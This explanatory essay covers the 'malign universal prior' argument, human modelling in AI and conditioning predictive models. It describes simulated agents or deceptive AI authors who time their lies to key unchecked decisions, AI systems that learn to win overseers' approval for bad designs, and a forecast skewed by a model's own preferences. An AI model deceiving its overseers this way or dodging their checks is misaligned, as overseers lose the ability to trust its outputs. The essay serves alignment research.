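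Mark Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then lies need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe. The agents who evolve there decide to lie, so the lie adds no bits to the program.

Their program still has to compete with honest ones. An honest program has to specify our universe and which camera, on which planet, produced the data, and that could take many bits. The agents can save some of these bits by targeting only predictors that would give the agents' universe a high weight and are making an important decision. Mark Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. These guesses imply an advantage of 30 to 40 bits for the agents.

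If the agents' program is 10 bits longer than the best honest one after counting this advantage, their lie shifts the prediction by about a tenth of a percentage point. If it is 10 bits shorter, their program determines 99.9% of the prediction. Whether the agents matter therefore depends on a small difference between two program lengths, and nobody has calculated either length.

### Lies within an error budget

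Solomonoff's method has a guarantee that seems to limit how much the agents can influence its predictions. If the list contains an honest program of K bits that gets every symbol right, the prior gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K), whatever else is on the list. The predictor's surprise at a symbol to which it gave probability p is −log₂ p. These surprises add up to −log₂ of the probability of the whole sequence, so their total is at most K, however long the sequence is.

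With a budget of K = 1,000 bits, a predictor can be 99% sure of the wrong symbol at most 150 times, because each such mistake uses up 6.6 bits. Any program whose agents print a wrong symbol is also eliminated immediately. Critics conclude that if you give the predictor enough data before asking it anything important, the agents will have no influence left.

The bound limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, but not how much harm they do. If the agents choose when to lie, all 150 mistakes could fall on the 150 decisions that matter most. More data wouldn't remove agents who never lie before those decisions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use the prior to predict what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. The predictor learns the real answer when the year is over, but by then the people have already acted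 on the prediction.

The guarantee also assumes that some program on the list computes the world correctly. The universal prior is uncomputable (no program can calculate it exactly), so a world whose course depends on the prior's predictions may have no correct program on the list. Suppose the accountant's company pays any invoice that the predictor expects it to pay. If the agents predict payment to an invented supplier, the company pays, and the prediction counts as correct.

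Some critics therefore see the malign prior as one symptom of a known weakness in Solomonoff's method, which deals poorly with worlds that contain the predictor. They expect a theory that fixed this weakness to get rid of the agents too. Defenders of the argument doubt this, because agents could still lie about questions whose answers nobody ever checks. In the invoice example, a better theory of prediction might not help much if nobody looks in the storeroom.

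### A predictor nobody can run

The universal prior can't be computed, so people could only ever use approximations, and it isn't clear that the argument applies to them. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two common defences of the method conflict. Philosophers usually defend its dependence on a programming language by saying that different versions converge as data accumulates, and its uncomputability by pointing to computable approximations. Neth's objection is that computable approximations don't always converge.

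The simulated agents also can't calculate the prior they are trying to influence, because they live inside a computer program. They would have to reason about whatever approximation people in other universes use. Sensible people would probably prefer fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe for long enough that life evolves and simulates other universes is extremely slow.

One proposal, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that takes 10^100 steps would get a penalty of about 332 bits, which could easily outweigh the agents' advantage. Mark Xu thinks this might help, but cites a counterargument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A fast program may work by searching for another procedure and then running it. If finding a quick procedure takes longer than finding a slow one, the fastest program overall may use the slow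 one, which could spend some of its running time pursuing its own aims.

Commenters on a 2025 essay by Cole Wyeth debated a version that a computer could run in principle, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its supporter noted that the bound on total errors still holds. Another commenter replied that a program with goals could stay well within the bound while carefully timing its false predictions, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining how the bound rules this out.

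### Is a simulated universe the cheapest explanation?

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth describes being partly won over by an argument that Wyeth used to think defeated itself. The earlier objection was that if good reasoning leads us to conclude that we are probably in a simulation run by meddlers, then we are right to take the meddlers into account.

Wyeth now thinks the universal prior is wrong here, because it doesn't include the assumption that whatever makes the predictions is part of the world. Under the prior, the data could come from the inside of a star or a random cloud of dust, so a program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor on an inhabited planet. Agents who simulate only decision makers avoid needing most of those bits. We don't need them either, because we know that anything making predictions about our universe must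 be somewhere in it.

Wyeth compares this to telling someone that a thinking creator probably made them, because they were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so they had better do what He wants. Few people would obey for that reason, but the universal prior gives the argument too much weight.

Even so, Wyeth doubts that the attack would work. The agents' universe has to be simple and has to produce life without the program describing that life. Life also has to appear fairly early, because specifying a very late moment may take many bits, a point Wyeth credits to Demski. The universe's inhabitants need enormous spare computing power and must care a great deal about other universes. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators who want different things. The target universe has to be computable, and the people in it have to be able to reason about their attackers.

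Mark Xu considers several of these obstacles and suggests how rival universes could avoid cancelling each other out. If a hundred universes want to push the same decision in different directions, each could act with a 1% probability. Each would then fully control the decision about 1% of the time.

Another objection is that the inhabitants of a simulated universe cannot tell which of their actions a program will read as output, so they must guess, and most guesses will be wrong. Defenders reply that the inhabitants can write the same message in many places at once, and that it only has to be easier to read than one particular camera on Earth, which nobody designed for such a program to read.

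Wyeth adds that the agents' influence should fade. They would interfere just after important moments, which Wyeth argues have short descriptions. The number of short descriptions is limited, so such moments must become rarer. As many of them pass without interference, the predictor will gradually come to treat interference as very unlikely. This could take many years, during which the predictor might still give some weight to interference around important decisions. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

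If it were, Mark Xu suggests choosing the version of the prior at random, using historical details that would take a lot of computation to simulate. The agents then couldn't know which version to target. Auditors who picked invoices at random would have a similar advantage, because the accountant would have no £10,000 limit to stay under.

### What carries over to predictors with limits

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the conclusion doesn't depend on Solomonoff's method. A reviewer of Mark Xu's essay agrees and tells a story about wizards who summon an intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it is itself and not a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. It decides the best explanation is that it lives in a simulation focused on its own point of view, and it begins to serve the simulators instead of the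 wizards. The reviewer thinks any powerful AI could make this mistake if it prefers simple explanations, explains its own observations directly, and can work out what other universes would be like.

Another commenter thought a human wouldn't act like this, because people's desires attach to concrete, vivid things. The commenter said no argument about other universes would persuade them to stab their family. The reviewer answered that people have done terrible things for the sake of heaven or hell. The commenter suspected that such people usually have more direct motives, such as hearing what they take to be God's voice.

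Training a neural network favours some ways of fitting the data over others that fit it equally well, even though the network doesn't keep a list of programs. Mark Xu notes that Christiano has applied roughly the same argument to this implicit bias. Modelling a deceiver would be an odd way for a network to become a good predictor, though, because a network able to run a model of an agent much cleverer than itself could use that computing power to predict directly.

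A deceiver that is no cleverer than the predictor can still mislead it by knowing things that the predictor accepts without checking. Suppose an accountant has invented a supplier, and his company's forecasting system learns that his notes are the best guide to which suppliers will deliver. Most of his suppliers are real, so his notes are nearly always right. The system doesn't share his aim, but its forecasts repeat whatever he writes, including the entry for the invented supplier. The company can catch this by checking some of the forecasts against what arrives in the storeroom, especially those on which large payments depend.

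### Systems that model people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give more practical reasons for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They ask researchers to put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. They mainly worry about losing an independent check. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for a new city, and experts examine the design. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about experts, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what impresses experts, their approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

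Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and that experts approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI has learned enough about the experts to get 80% of its bad designs approved, the chance falls to 53%. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to students who prepare for a test by studying old tests instead of the subject.

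Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about bugs. A system that models people well is close in design to one that manipulates them, and if a programmer accidentally reversed the sign of a system's objective, the result would be safer if the objective concerned puzzles rather than human wellbeing. They also raise the possibility that a detailed model of a person could itself suffer. Another of their concerns is the one behind the malign prior. Because people are agents, they think a system built to predict people is more likely, though only slightly, to contain parts that act like agents with aims of their own.

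In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Garrabrant tells Rohin Shah of DeepMind that modelling people is "close" to manipulating them, in the sense that an overseer would struggle to tell which one a system was doing. It is much easier to check that a system is thinking about physics and not people than to check that its thoughts about people are honest.

Shah agreed that telling them apart is harder, but was more optimistic about overseers. Shah thought that how much a system learns about people depends mostly on its task, not on whether people give the feedback. Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this. If people judge a system's reasoning as well as its answers, the system will learn about them from their judgements. Shah guessed that such feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a sales system only about 1% more.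 Shah said the factor of ten was made up.

Shah also thought that avoiding human models would protect people only temporarily. A system somewhat cleverer than us that had never studied people probably couldn't trick us, but a vastly cleverer one with its own goals might want more resources, quickly learn about people because they were in the way, and act against them. Oversight at least gives developers a chance to instil the right aims before that happens.

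A system that predicts a liar has to model people. To predict the accountant's next delivery note, it has to know what will convince the clerk, and it could use that knowledge to convince the clerk itself. The same knowledge would help it get a weak forecast past the investigator if its training rewarded forecasts that she found persuasive. One commenter on the conversation proposed a compromise, an AI with unlimited skill at physical tasks that understands people no better than a five-year-old does. Such an AI might be suitable for designing bridges, but it would be useless for catching embezzlers.

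### Text that a deceptive AI might have written

Language models simulate the writers of texts, and some of those writers are now AI systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines the consequences, treating a language model as a predictor of the world that a user steers with a prompt. If a prompt begins like a research paper, the model predicts how such a paper would continue, and the continuation depends on who the model predicts would be writing it.

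Suppose a user wants a solution to a very hard problem and prompts a model with the opening of a report that solves it, without mentioning AI. The model assigns a 98% probability to a person having written a given report on this subject and 2% to a deceptive AI system having written it. One human report in 10,000 solves the problem, and so does one AI report in ten. By Bayes' rule, if the report solves the problem, there is a 95% chance that a deceptive AI wrote it. A perfectly accurate predictor would then write what that AI would write, including anything the AI would put in to mislead its readers.

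The predictor has no aims here and has made no error, so making it more accurate would only improve the imitation. Hubinger and colleagues point out that users might not realise the model is predicting another AI. They mainly recommend wording the request so that the most likely author is someone you would want to hear from, such as a human expert. If the user in the example asked for something that one in ten human reports could also provide, the chance of a deceptive author would fall back to 2%. This approach therefore works best for tasks that people could do, or almost do, themselves. Hubinger and colleagues think such careful wording is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from language models.

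What the model writes also depends on what it has learned about how deceptive AIs behave. A model trained on text that says little about scheming AIs, such as the filtered text Tice and colleagues used, might write a schemer that deceives clumsily, which would be safer for readers.

The investigator can use the same remedy by asking what an experienced auditor would say about the accountant's next move, rather than asking for his next email, which would be written to fool a clerk. She gets much the same information from a character who has no reason to fool anyone.

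### Looking for the effect in trained networks

A modelled deceiver's influence would show up as a shift in his favour in the model's forecasts about things other than his own behaviour. A convincing forgery would not show this if somebody had asked the model for one. Researchers could give a model a file of the accountant's emails and ask how likely it is that last month's paper arrived. In one version of the file, he would want the clerk to think it arrived, so that she pays for it. In the other, he would want her to think it never came, so that he can pocket a refund. The two versions would otherwise be identical. A good forecaster discounts evidence that suits a known liar. If the forecast leaned towards "arrived" in the first version and "never came" in the second, his aim would be affecting it.

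Even that result might only show that the model agrees with whoever it is reading about. To look for behaviour more like scheming, the researchers could tell the model that the investigator will check some forecasts against the storeroom, while other forecasts will go straight to the payments team. A bias only in the unchecked forecasts would suggest that the modelled accountant was choosing when to lie. The researchers could then remove the representation of his goal from the network's activations, as others have done with personas, and see whether the bias disappeared.

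Nobody appears to have published a test like this, or a case in which a deceiver that a network was only predicting influenced the network's other predictions. The closest result is the coin toss experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the Assistant's reluctance to help poison a city's water skewed the forecast of a toss the Assistant couldn't control. The forecast also determined what the Assistant would have to do next, just as the predictor's forecast determined whether the company paid the invoice.

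But the Assistant is the network's default character, and the experiment doesn't show that a character described in a prompt could have the same effect. There was also no sign that the Assistant planned anything, and in this case its preference was a good one. The researchers could repeat the experiment with the model playing the accountant and the toss deciding whether the company audits him. If the coin started to land in his favour, they could tell the model that the role was over and toss it again.
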